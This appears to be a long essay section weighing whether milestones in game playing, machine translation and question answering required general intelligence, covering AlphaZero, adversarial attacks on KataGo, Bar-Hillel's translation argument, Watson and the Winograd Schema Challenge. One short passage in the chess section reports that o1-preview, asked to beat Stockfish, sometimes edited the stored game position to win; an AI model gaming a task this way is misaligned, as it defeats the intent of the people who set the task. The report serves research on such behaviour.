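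Smithsonian magazine's *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go* reported in January 2016 that AlphaGo had beaten the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Jon Diamond, president of the British Go Association, said he had not expected this for another five to ten years. Before his March match against the program, Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, was confident of winning "at least this time", but he lost 4–1.

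Hut had estimated a hundred years for Go, which took nineteen, while Simon had given chess ten years and it took forty. The two games therefore give little support to either optimists or pessimists. The newspaper's idea that victory at Go would be a sign of real intelligence is harder to judge. AlphaGo had learned something like the pattern recognition that programmers had failed to write down, and the same general technique of training large neural networks was transforming other parts of AI. But AlphaGo, like Deep Blue, could not discuss poetry.

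DeepMind then removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go entirely by playing against itself, and in 2017 AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A single network takes in a position and gives a probability *p* for each move and a prediction *v* of the result. A tree search that uses those outputs then finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. After each game, training adjusts the network to reduce

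(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

where *z* is the actual result, *π* is the share of the search that went to each move, and the sum runs over the moves. (A further small term keeps the network's weights from growing too large.) The network learns to predict who wins and to guess at once what the search took longer to find. The next search starts from better guesses, and the cycle repeats.

In a hundred-game match against Stockfish, then one of the best conventional chess engines, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest. It examined far fewer positions a second than Stockfish, though still far more than any person could. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) gives the rates as 80,000 for AlphaZero and 70 million for Stockfish.

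The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with being the first program to show that a program can be both general and strong. This is true of the learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. The chess network takes in chess positions and outputs chess moves, so it cannot take a Go position as input. AlphaZero was therefore three narrow systems built with one method, which makes it the same sort of evidence about the requirement claim as Deep Blue. It is stronger evidence against a related idea, that narrow systems must be slow and laborious to build because experts have to supply the knowledge for each one. AlphaZero showed that this expert knowledge was no longer needed for games with exact rules and a clear winner.

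### How to beat a superhuman Go program

In 1996 Kasparov looked for positions that Deep Blue misjudged. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, automated that search for Go. They targeted KataGo, the strongest program available to the public, which learns by self-play much as AlphaZero did. They trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could consult KataGo's network to see how it would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's weights. In the game, it could only place stones or pass.

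The first adversary exploited the end of the game. KataGo, with its search turned off, would pass when it seemed to have won, and the adversary would pass too. KataGo then lost under the scoring rules in use because a few of the adversary's stones were still in KataGo's territory. Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing too early and started again.

The second adversary exploited a flaw in how KataGo judged the board. It let KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones with a ring of its own, then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The adversary won more than 97% of games when KataGo played at a strength well above any human's, and 72% when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

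The adversary loses to ordinary amateurs, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. Human experts who studied its games could use the same strategy without a computer's help to beat several superhuman programs consistently.

KataGo's developer responded by adding positions of this kind to its training, and the original adversary stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested how far such defences go by training new adversaries against the improved versions. They also built their own defence, in which KataGo and an adversary trained against each other in turn for nine rounds. Some of the results were:

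| Defended program | Positions KataGo searched per move | Games won by the new adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on attack positions | 512 | 91% |
| The same program, against a different adversary | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo of May 2024, with further such training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| The same program, against a different adversary | 65,536 | 42% |

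Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play at about 64 positions per move, so the program in every row is stronger than any person. The 91% came from a new attack in which KataGo gives away two stones and cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The other four adversaries all used variations on the ring attack. A third defence, replacing KataGo's neural network with a different type, also failed against ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself seldom faces an opponent that exploits its weaknesses.

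The defences made attacks harder to find, and the attacks worked less often when KataGo searched more. But even after a great many examples, KataGo still lost to new variants, while a novice who has seen the ring once can learn to avoid it in all its forms. This is good evidence for Davis's deeper point about abstraction, from programs far stronger than the Deep Blue he was writing about. It does not revive the requirement claim, since KataGo still beats every human who plays ordinary Go. How much such failures should count against calling a task solved is a separate question, which also arises for tasks much less well defined than a board game.

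### Language models at the chessboard

Hofstadter imagined a program that could beat anyone at chess but would rather talk about poetry. Large language models readily talk about poetry, but in 2025 most of them played chess badly. That August, Google's Kaggle platform held a knockout tournament for eight general models, which had to choose moves without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final. Kimi K2 went out in the first round because it repeatedly failed to produce legal moves. Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, estimated o3's rating at about 1,200 and Grok 4's at about 800, the level of casual players.

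Carlsen's peak rating is 2,882, and Stockfish is rated around 3,600 on computer rating lists. Under the standard formula, a player rated *D* points below an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points per game. Against Stockfish, Carlsen would expect a little under two points per hundred games, and o3 about one point per million. These figures are rough because computer and human ratings come from separate pools of players, but no plausible correction would close the gap. By February 2026, two newer models, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, led Kaggle's chess ranking, which compares language models with one another. Dedicated engines were still far stronger.

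A general model that can use a computer has little need to play well itself, because it can run Stockfish and copy the moves. It may also find other ways to win. In early 2025, Palisade Research told several models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes edited the file that stored the position to give itself a winning one.

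## Machine translation

The best machine translators are now large language models that can do many other things, whereas in chess, dedicated engines still beat every general model by a wide margin. For several pairs of languages, people rate these models' translations above those of professional translators. Bar-Hillel (1960) famously argued in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* that machines could never translate this well, because a translator has to know about the world as well as about languages, and nobody could give a machine that knowledge.

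### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, made his argument in an appendix to a long survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960). In it he recalled that in June 1952 he had probably been the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, he estimated, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people were working on it full-time. Many of them were aiming at fully automatic translation of high quality, which he thought unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". He counted the work of an average qualified translator as high quality, mistakes included, which is a far lower standard than translating every possible text correctly, something people can't do either.

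Bar-Hillel's example is a story about a child called John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The story continues, "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing implement or a small enclosure for children to play in, and most languages have a separate word for each, so a translator has to choose. Every competent reader chooses the enclosure at once. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same.

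Readers can tell which kind of pen is meant because they know that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen, which the story doesn't mention. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field, thought that a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers because they bring their knowledge to the text. A program that relied instead on associating pens with ink would correctly choose the French *plume* in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would also choose it, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen".

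When Bar-Hillel put this argument to colleagues, they first asked why they couldn't just give the machine the knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". The number of facts people know is, in a sense, infinite. Someone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. He granted that a machine might conceivably make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it draw the right ones in the right circumstances.

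He admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and thought a whole scientific article might not contain one. But as long as they occur sometimes, a person has to check the machine's work. He also warned against extrapolating from early progress. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has tens of thousands of possible renderings and a program cuts these to about eighty. The program has dealt with the easy words, but four hard ones remain, with three possible translations each. He argued that the last 20% of the work would take many times the effort of the first 80%, "with a few percent remaining beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

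Bar-Hillel argued, or came close to arguing, that translating as well as an average professional requires broad knowledge of the world and the ability to draw inferences from it. In the appendix he also called fully automatic high-quality translation a dream that will not come true in the foreseeable future, and in the survey he wrote that it never will. Both predictions assume that nobody could supply a machine with the necessary knowledge. If that assumption is false, he could still be right about what translation requires.

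### Masterman's reply

Bar-Hillel had circulated an earlier version of the argument in February 1959, and Margaret Masterman of the Cambridge Language Research Unit replied within three months. In *Fictitious Sentences in Language* (Masterman, 1959), she called his example, "The box was in the pen", a trick sentence. She pointed out that it reverses an ordinary sentence, "The pen was in the box", and reported that English speakers failed to understand the reversed version when they heard it.

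She then set conditions for a fair counterexample. It had to come from a real text, with at least a page of context, and people had to be able to understand it. It also had to expose an inconsistency in a method of translation rather than a gap, since any method has gaps. She added that human translators fail too, and gave "he shot the wrong woman" as a simple English sentence that nobody can translate into French. As a fair test, she proposed the opening paragraph of Caesar's *Gallic War*, which is full of inversions and omitted words. She didn't believe any existing program could translate it.

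These conditions are sensible for judging typical performance, but they don't refute the argument, because Bar-Hillel had offered to find printed Russian sentences that any program then in prospect would fail to translate correctly.

Masterman also suggested that, because writers usually prepare their readers for an unusual sentence, a machine could look for that preparation. To show how, she wrote a longer story in which John's mother puts his box in the play-pen and John fills the pen with cushions, books and an inkstand. A program that counted words and phrases would find that "play-pen" and "in the pen" are frequent, and could then translate "pen" the same way throughout. She advised turning the machine "not into a mathematician, but into a sociologist", an observer of how people use words.

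The program succeeds on her story because the story contains the word "play-pen". Bar-Hillel's version has no such word, so the program has nothing to count. Still, looking for structure in language as people use it is much closer to what eventually worked than anything Bar-Hillel recommended, although the counts had to come from millions of other texts.

### Translation by counting

Around 1990 a group at IBM that included Peter Brown and Robert Mercer built a translation program out of the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. They gave it hardly any linguistic rules. A program of this kind, translating an English sentence *e*, looks for the French sentence *f* that maximises

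P(*f*) × P(*e* | *f*).

The first factor is how probable *f* is as French, which the program estimates from a large amount of French text. The second is how probable *e* is as a translation of *f*, which it estimates from paired texts. The program finds which words correspond by repeatedly counting how often they appear together in these pairs. If *das Haus* is paired with "the house" and *das Buch* with "the book", then *das* appears with "the" both times and is probably its translation, which leaves *Haus* for "house".

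Some invented numbers show how such a program might translate "pen" in the sentence about John's box. The French for a playpen is *parc*, which also means "park". Suppose that *stylo*, the writing implement, corresponds to "pen" 90% of the time and *parc* only 1% of the time, but that *dans le parc* is 200 times as common in French as *dans le stylo*. Then *stylo* scores 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and *parc* scores 0.01 × 200 = 2. The program chooses the right word, but only because the French often write about parks. If *dans le parc* were less than 90 times as common as *dans le stylo*, it would choose *stylo*.

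Bar-Hillel had warned that a translation machine should never make decisions "on purely frequential reasons", because the result would be smooth text with errors that the reader had no way to notice. He wanted the machine to show a human editor all the possible renderings instead. Statistical programs relied on frequencies anyway, and they became the standard method because they improved as their makers added text, without anyone having to write more rules.

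Dedicated neural translation replaced them in the middle of the 2010s. A neural network reads the whole source sentence and writes the translation one word at a time. In 2014 Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio added a mechanism called attention. Before writing each word, the network gives every source word a weight *α*, with the weights adding up to one, and forms the weighted average

*c* = *α*₁*h*₁ + *α*₂*h*₂ + ... + *α*ₙ*h*ₙ,

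where each *h* is a list of numbers representing one source word in its context. The network learns how to set the weights from examples. A word such as "toy" can therefore influence the translation of "pen" from some distance away, whereas the statistical programs mostly looked at a few neighbouring words. Training adjusts the network to make the human translators' choices more probable. If those translators tend to put toys in playpens, the network can pick up the habit without any entry on the sizes of things.

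Google switched to a neural system in 2016. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu et al.) reported that it made an average of 60% fewer errors than its statistical predecessor when people judged translations of isolated, simple sentences. These systems were narrow, and their only knowledge of the world came from the texts they were trained on. They still made much more progress than Bar-Hillel's argument would suggest, but they did not yet match professional translators.

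### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018 a team at Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators at translating Chinese news into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, by Hassan and colleagues, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores bilingual judges gave to human and machine translations. The system met that definition, at least on the news stories in one public test set.

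Two replies appeared within months. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators to compare the same human and machine translations. The translators had no significant preference as to accuracy when they saw single sentences, but when they saw whole documents, they preferred the human translations for both accuracy and fluency. If a machine translates a name differently in two sentences, for example, nobody can see the error by reading either sentence alone. Toral, Castilho, Hu and Way found that part of the Chinese test material had itself been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. The human translations were better on the text originally written in Chinese.

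The claim was premature, and the criticisms of it changed how researchers run such tests. At the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), organisers now give systems whole documents and use only texts originally written in the source language.

### Human translators in the rankings

WMT's rankings also include the work of professional translators, which judges score alongside the machines' output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, collected the results from the 2022 to 2024 campaigns in which annotators marked and classified every error.

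| Year | Translation | Rank of the human version | Human segments with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two versions) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
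| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two versions) | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

Human translation came first for five of the six language pairs in 2022 and 2023 and for none of the three in 2024. The change is striking but rests on few cases. Only one language pair appears in all three years, and the quality of the human translations varies a lot. The 2023 Chinese-to-English human translation came twelfth, a year before the supposed turning point, perhaps only because it was poor.

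The 2025 competition was larger and deliberately harder. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues selected much of the text with a program that estimates difficulty (*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, 2025). For most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translated passage and then scored it from 0 to 100. Human translation came first or joint first for six of the 15 pairs that included it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model, was the best or joint best machine translator for 14 of 16 pairs and equalled or beat the human translators for ten.

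The scores behind these averages differ widely between languages. The human translators outscored Gemini when translating into Icelandic, 87.5 to 77.6, but Gemini outscored them into Russian, 83.4 to 70.5. Both scored below 10 into Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with little written text to learn from, and machines often produced Swahili instead.

How far to trust these rankings depends on who is judging. WMT's translators are professionals, but as Kocmi and colleagues noted, their work doesn't get the editing that a published novel or a sworn translation would. The annotators may also work too fast. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT annotators with better-qualified ones using a more thorough procedure. The WMT annotators spent a median of 34 seconds on each passage, while the others spent more than six minutes and found about seven times as many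 errors. Even with WMT's own procedure, better-qualified annotators found five times as many.

If hurried judges miss the machines' subtler errors, human translations should do better when judges look more closely, and some evidence suggests they do. For two language pairs in 2025, Japanese to Chinese and English to Korean, professional translators classified every error, and human translations came first or joint first in both. But the 2024 rankings used the same detailed method, and the human translations lost. A researcher who re-annotated 40 of the 2025 documents in Serbian found that the official annotators had overlooked nonexistent words and marked correct passages as wrong, but Gemini still came out clearly ahead of the human translator.

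Automatic scoring is a worse guide than human judgment. In 2025 the system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic rankings for all but one pair but did considerably less well with human judges, possibly because its developers had trained it on similar automatic scores. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) also ranked that year's entries automatically, so its results call for caution. Translations that people had written from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, well behind the leading language models, while post-edited human translations had an average rank of 1.3, ahead of everything else. Post-editing normally means correcting a machine's draft. If it does here, the top-ranked translations came from the combination of machine and human editor that Bar-Hillel recommended in 1960.

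### Sentences chosen to defeat the machines

Bar-Hillel's argument was about the sentences a machine still gets wrong when it translates nearly everything else correctly, and ordinary tests contain few of those. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues (2026) set out to collect them in the Last Translation Benchmark. Its first version has 3,456 items in 109 languages, which contributors submitted between May and September 2026.

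A contributor writes a text, or supplies an image or recording, together with a correct translation and one or more rules that any acceptable translation must satisfy. The website then runs up to ten translation systems on the source material. The item qualifies only if the contributor's translation satisfies all the rules and no more than two of the ten systems do. A second person who knows both languages then checks that a good human translator could be expected to succeed. Contributors needed about ten attempts to find each valid item.

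One item to be translated into Czech is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record". The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine and also means "sister". Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol all used it, although only men can hold a men's record. The human translator wrote *zdravotníci*, a masculine word for health workers. As with Bar-Hillel's sentence, the grammar leaves the choice open, and a fact that every reader knows settles it. The sentence would probably fail Masterman's test, since somebody made it up, but it is easy to understand.

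Zouhar and colleagues scored 29 systems on the 911 items they judged most useful, using a language model to check each translation against the rules. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 37% to 44% of the items, depending on which model did the checking, and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 28% to 36%. Google Translate passed fewer than 4%. The human translations passed at least 90%, but they were bound to do well because the translators also wrote the rules. Google and OpenAI now have stronger models. The low scores reflect how the items were chosen, and Zouhar and colleagues call the benchmark a stress test that does not estimate the quality of typical translations.

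On average, the language models tested both with and without hints passed 7% of the items unaided and 90% when they first read the rules as hints. Some rules nearly give the answer away, for instance by explaining what an ambiguous word means. Others contain information the model already has, such as that men hold men's records. In those cases, the unaided model fails to apply what it has learned to the sentence. Asking the models to write their own rules before translating raised the average only to 13%.

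People overlook the same errors. Annotators fluent in both languages scored a sample of the translations twice, first without seeing the rules and then after reading them. The score for the human translations rose from 81 to 91 out of 100, while Gemini's fell from 77 to 68. Gemini's drop fits Bar-Hillel's prediction that fluent machine output would present its mistakes in a "misleading and soothing disguise".

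### Which of Bar-Hillel's claims failed

Bar-Hillel's claim that machines would never translate as well as an average professional has failed for many language pairs. He asked for a comparison of averages, and on average Gemini 2.5 Pro equalled or beat professional translators for ten of 15 language pairs in 2025. A few bad mistakes about nurses don't change that result, because he allowed for mistakes by human translators too. His milder claim, that it would not happen in the foreseeable future, held up for more than half a century.

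Bar-Hillel's argument against fully automatic, high-quality translation failed because the universal encyclopedia he thought impossible turned out to be possible. He assumed that people would have to supply the facts and a scheme for drawing inferences from them, which really would have been hopeless. Large language models instead learn by predicting text, including encyclopedias, so nobody has to decide in advance which facts will matter. A model predicts better if it has learned how big toy boxes are, and better still if it can infer that a room with eight chairs has more than five.

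The last few percent are not impossible to translate either, since the models could translate many of the hardest items once they were told what to look for. But he was right that such cases would remain a problem long after the easy ones were solved, and that readers would find them hard to spot.

His claim that translation requires broad knowledge has held up much better. Dedicated translation systems improved for 25 years without such knowledge, but the systems that finally matched professional translators had it. NLLB, Meta's dedicated translation network, scored 24 into Icelandic in 2025, against Gemini's 78, and passed about 2% of the Last Translation Benchmark. NLLB is also older and much smaller than Gemini, which weakens this evidence. A fair test would need a network of Gemini's size trained only on translations, and there are probably not enough translations in the world to train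 one.

Broad knowledge is not the same as general intelligence, though. If translating as well as an average professional requires general intelligence, then Gemini 2.5 Pro already had it in 2025.

The equivalence claim came closer to the truth than its critics might have expected. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's large language models, and tested it mainly on translation between a few European languages. With far more text and computing power, the same design also produced general models, though nobody turned a finished translator into a general intelligence.

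## Question answering and common-sense reasoning

A translator needs broad knowledge only for certain sentences, but someone who answers questions on any subject, phrased in any way, needs it all the time. They have to work out what the questioner wants, find the relevant facts and notice when a possible answer makes no sense. This seemed to require general knowledge and real understanding, and Yampolskiy classed question answering as AI-complete.

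Around 2011, two projects tested machines on opposite kinds of questions. IBM built a machine to answer quiz questions, which are hard for people because they draw on so many facts. Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed questions so easy that people hardly notice there is anything to answer. IBM's machine won its contest in 2011, but machines did not solve Levesque's questions until 2019.

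### How Watson answered a clue

After Deep Blue, IBM wanted another public contest and settled on *Jeopardy!*, an American television quiz. The host reads out a clue, the first of three contestants to press a buzzer may respond, and a wrong response costs as much as a right one earns. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) describes IBM's program for playing it.

The clues were too varied for ready-made answers. In a sample of 20,000, the team found 2,500 different words for the kind of answer required, such as "country", "film" or "maneuver", and the 200 most frequent covered less than half the clues. Looking up the answer in a database worked for fewer than 2%. IBM's previous question-answering program, which four people had worked on for six years, got 13% of a sample of clues right. Winning contestants typically answered 40% to 50% of the clues in a game and got 85%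 to 95% of those right.

Watson first analysed the clue. One clue asked which two states a traveller might be re-entering when crossing Florida's northern border. Watson could extract from this the type of answer (states) and a relation (they border Florida to the north). It could also split a clue into parts. To find the northernmost of the four countries that had no diplomatic relations with the United States, it would first find the four and then compare them.

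Next it generated several hundred candidate answers by running many searches through a stored library of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news reports and books, and taking names and titles from the results. The right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85% of clues. If it was missing, later steps could not add it. A quick filter then cut the list to about 100.

Most of the work went into scoring the evidence. Watson searched again for passages that mentioned each candidate alongside the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rated them. For the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", one passage read "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". A scorer that counts shared words rates Ford and Nixon about equally, but one that compares grammatical structure rates Nixon higher, because the answer must be the person who received the pardon. Other scorers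 checked places and dates. For a clue about who became a tax collector in Andalusia in 1594, the two leading candidates were Cervantes and Thoreau, and Watson could rule out Thoreau because he was born in 1817.

Finally, Watson combined the scores into a confidence level, using weights it had learned from old clues with known answers. Confidence mattered because the game penalized wrong answers. If a program could answer 40 of 100 clues correctly and could identify those 40 perfectly, it could answer them and only 10 others and be right 80% of the time, instead of 40% if it answered every clue. By 2010 Watson was right about 85% of the time on the 70% of clues it was most confident about. An early version had needed two hours per clue on a single processor, so IBM spread the work over some 2,500 processor cores to get an answer in three to five seconds.

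### Toronto and the missing leg

In February 2011 Watson played *Jeopardy!* against Ken Jennings, who had once won 74 games in a row, and Brad Rutter, another champion. It finished with $77,147 to Jennings's $24,000 and Rutter's $21,600 (Markoff, 2011, *Computer Wins on ‘Jeopardy!’*). The margin somewhat exaggerates the difference in knowledge, because Watson could press the buzzer within 10 milliseconds when it was confident. In one round it was first on 24 of 30 clues, presumably including many that its opponents also knew.

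Watson's most famous mistake came in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle of that war. Watson answered Toronto instead of Chicago. Ferrucci explained that Watson gave little weight to category titles, because the answers in a category about American cities can be people or European cities. Watson's confidence in its answer was low, and it had bet only $947.

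Watson made a less famous but more fundamental mistake on the clue "It was this anatomical oddity of US gymnast George Eyser". It answered "leg", but the right answer was that he was missing one. As MIT Technology Review pointed out, people know without thinking that a leg is a part of the body and not an oddity. Ferrucci explained in eWeek's *IBM's Watson Ties for Lead on Jeopardy but Makes Some Doozies* that the computer "wouldn't know that a missing leg is odder than anything else". Watson had found the relevant body part but lacked a fact so obvious that encyclopedias seldom include it.

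Winning at *Jeopardy!* therefore doesn't require general intelligence. Watson was less narrow than Deep Blue, since the team adapted it to a different set of factual questions within a few weeks, raising its accuracy on them from about 35% to more than 60%. But it still needed questions with short answers that already existed in writing. Ferrucci and colleagues had warned before the match that a win would not settle question answering the way Deep Blue may have settled chess.

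### Watson in medicine

IBM hoped to sell Watson to doctors and chose cancer as its showpiece. Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care* (2017), an investigation by the medical news site STAT, described how the product, Watson for Oncology, worked. A couple of dozen doctors at one New York hospital told the system how to treat each kind of patient. Its recommendations came from these doctors, and Watson searched the medical literature for articles to accompany them. This made it something like the expert systems of the 1980s. Training it this way on seven types of cancer took nearly six years.

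Doctors elsewhere often disagreed with those in New York. In a Danish study, Watson's advice matched local specialists' advice in about 33% of cases, and the hospital decided not to buy it. In other countries, agreement was as high as 96% for some cancers. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent more than $60 million on a separate Watson project before shelving it. According to Dark Daily, STAT reported in 2018 that internal IBM documents described some of Watson's recommendations as "unsafe and incorrect". In 2022, IBM agreed to sell its health division's data business (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

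Watson struggled partly because medical records are full of abbreviations, shorthand and errors. The leader of the Texas project said that teaching a machine to read them was much harder than anyone had expected. IBM researchers did extend Watson to diagnostic questions based on summaries of patients' cases (Lally, Bagchi and colleagues, *WatsonPaths*, 2017). But in much of cancer care, the medical literature doesn't contain the answer. STAT's reporters watched three specialists decide, with hardly any evidence, what Watson should recommend when bladder cancer persists after six rounds of chemotherapy. A more intelligent machine would have lacked that evidence too, so Watson's failure in medicine only partly reflects its intelligence.

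### A test that word statistics should not pass

Levesque wanted to test for the kind of knowledge that Watson lacked when it answered "leg". His best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is obviously the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the suitcase. Levesque called such a pair of sentences a Winograd schema, after the computer scientist Terry Winograd. Winograd's 1972 thesis contained a pair about councilmen who refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence in one version and advocated it in the other.

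In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern proposed replacing the Turing test, which they thought rewarded evasive chat, with a test made of these sentences. The twin sentences were the main safeguard against cheating. A program that always chooses the noun nearest the pronoun will be right about one twin and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average if the testers pick a twin at random.

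The writers also had to avoid sentences that a program could settle by matching words. "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant" fails because pills can't be pregnant. A sentence about a racecar that zooms past a school bus because it is going so fast also fails, since "racecar" and "fast" often occur together. Replacing the racecar with a delivery truck makes the sentence acceptable. A good schema was supposed to be "Google-proof", meaning that no obvious statistics from a large collection of text would reliably give the answer. The answer also had to be obvious to an untrained adult, nicknamed "your Aunt Edna".

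Levesque and colleagues believed that a program would need common-sense knowledge about space, time, emotions, social life and much else to pass the Winograd Schema Challenge. They expected that its programmers would have to write this knowledge in a formal language, though they were willing to be surprised. They claimed that the test required common sense, which is only a part of general intelligence.

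Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, was more cautious about the Winograd Schema Challenge. In February 2011 he wrote to Ernest Davis that it would attract "very smart engineering types" who would find clever tricks for this one kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*, by Vid Kocijan, Davis, Morgenstern and two others, quotes the email at length and concludes that Hofstadter was right.

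### From guessing to 90%

The only Winograd Schema Challenge contest took place in 2016. Its first round used 60 pronoun problems from published texts, without the twin sentences that Winograd schemas have, and the best of six programs got 58% right. According to New York University's *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, the organisers awarded no prize and did not hold the second round.

Most entrants had written down the knowledge needed for the published examples, which was useless for new ones. Reasoning was not the main obstacle. Arpit Sharma's 2019 reasoning program solved 84% of the schemas when people analysed each sentence and supplied the background facts, but fewer than half when another program analysed the sentences. Bar-Hillel had made a similar point about his universal encyclopedia.

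Language models got round this by learning from text. The basic method is to replace the pronoun with each candidate in turn, giving "because the trophy is too big" and "because the suitcase is too big", and to choose the version to which the model assigns the higher probability. Kocijan and colleagues collected the results on the standard set of 273 sentences:

| Year | System | Extra training on similar problems | Correct |
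|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Hand-written rules with web searches | No | 57.1% |
| 2018 | Small language models (Trinh and Le) | No | 63.7% |
| 2019 | GPT-2 | No | 70.7% |
| May 2019 | BERT | Yes | 72.5% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa | Yes, on WinoGrande | 90.1% |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | No | 88.3% |

Google trained BERT, a neural network, to fill in missing words. Kocijan trained it further on Wikipedia sentences in which a noun occurs twice, hiding the second occurrence and having BERT choose the missing noun. RoBERTa is a version of BERT that was trained for longer. People scored 92% on 143 of the Winograd schemas in one study and 86.5% on the whole set in another, so a score of 90% is about human level.

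### WinoGrande and the shortcuts

More than half of the almost 18-point gain in 2019 came from the stronger model. Sakaguchi and colleagues found that RoBERTa reached 83.1% even when trained on an older, smaller set of problems. The rest of the gain came from a much larger training set. Davis could write only about three good schemas an hour, but Sakaguchi's team paid online workers to write some 44,000 similar sentences for *WinoGrande* (2019), which was also meant to be a harder test than the original.

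To make the test harder, WinoGrande filtered out sentences that were too easy. It used RoBERTa to turn each sentence into a list of numbers, then trained many simple classifiers on random samples of these lists. If more than three quarters of the classifiers got a sentence right, word associations probably revealed its answer, and the sentence became a candidate for removal. About 12,000 sentences remained. People scored 94% on them, and RoBERTa scored 79% after training. By 2021 a larger model had reached 91%.

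As a side effect, the filter often removed one twin and kept the other. By the count of Kocijan and colleagues, more than half of the remaining sentences had no twin, so they had lost the main safeguard of the original design. Many had other faults. In one, a doctor diagnoses Justin with bipolar disorder and Robert with anxiety, and the reader has to say who had terrible nerves, but the association between "anxiety" and "nerves" gives away the answer. In another, a waiter can't cover round tables with square tablecloths because one or the other "were square", and the reader has to say which.

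Paul Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that simple word patterns also solve 37 of the 273 original schemas. For example, if someone sells a house, buys a new one and "will be moving out of it", a search engine is enough to work out that "it" means the old house, because "moving out of his old house" is a common phrase and "moving out of his new house" almost never appears. Yanai Elazar and colleagues argued in 2021 that much of the apparent progress on the schemas came from lenient scoring, clues of this kind and knowledge that models picked up from large training sets. When they corrected for these, the models' scores fell considerably.

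Models' scores also depend on wording. *WinoWhat* (2025) paraphrased the WinoGrande validation sentences, and every model tested did worse on the new versions. Memorisation of test items explained little of the drop, which suggests that the models relied partly on familiar phrasing.

### A flawed test, or real common sense?

Kocijan and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed. They had assumed that a machine must use common sense to interpret these pronouns because people do, and they later decided this was a mistake. Even when models chose the right noun, they often could not pick the right explanation for it. Davis and Morgenstern deserve credit for reaching this verdict on a challenge they had helped to design.

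But the known shortcuts are too weak to explain the scores. A program that got Trichelair's 37 sentences right and guessed the other 236 would average 57%, while RoBERTa got 90%. RoBERTa may have picked up subtler patterns from its thousands of practice sentences, but GPT-3 did almost as well without such practice. OpenAI found 132 of the schemas in GPT-3's training data, but *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) reports that its score was only 2.6% lower on schemas not found there.

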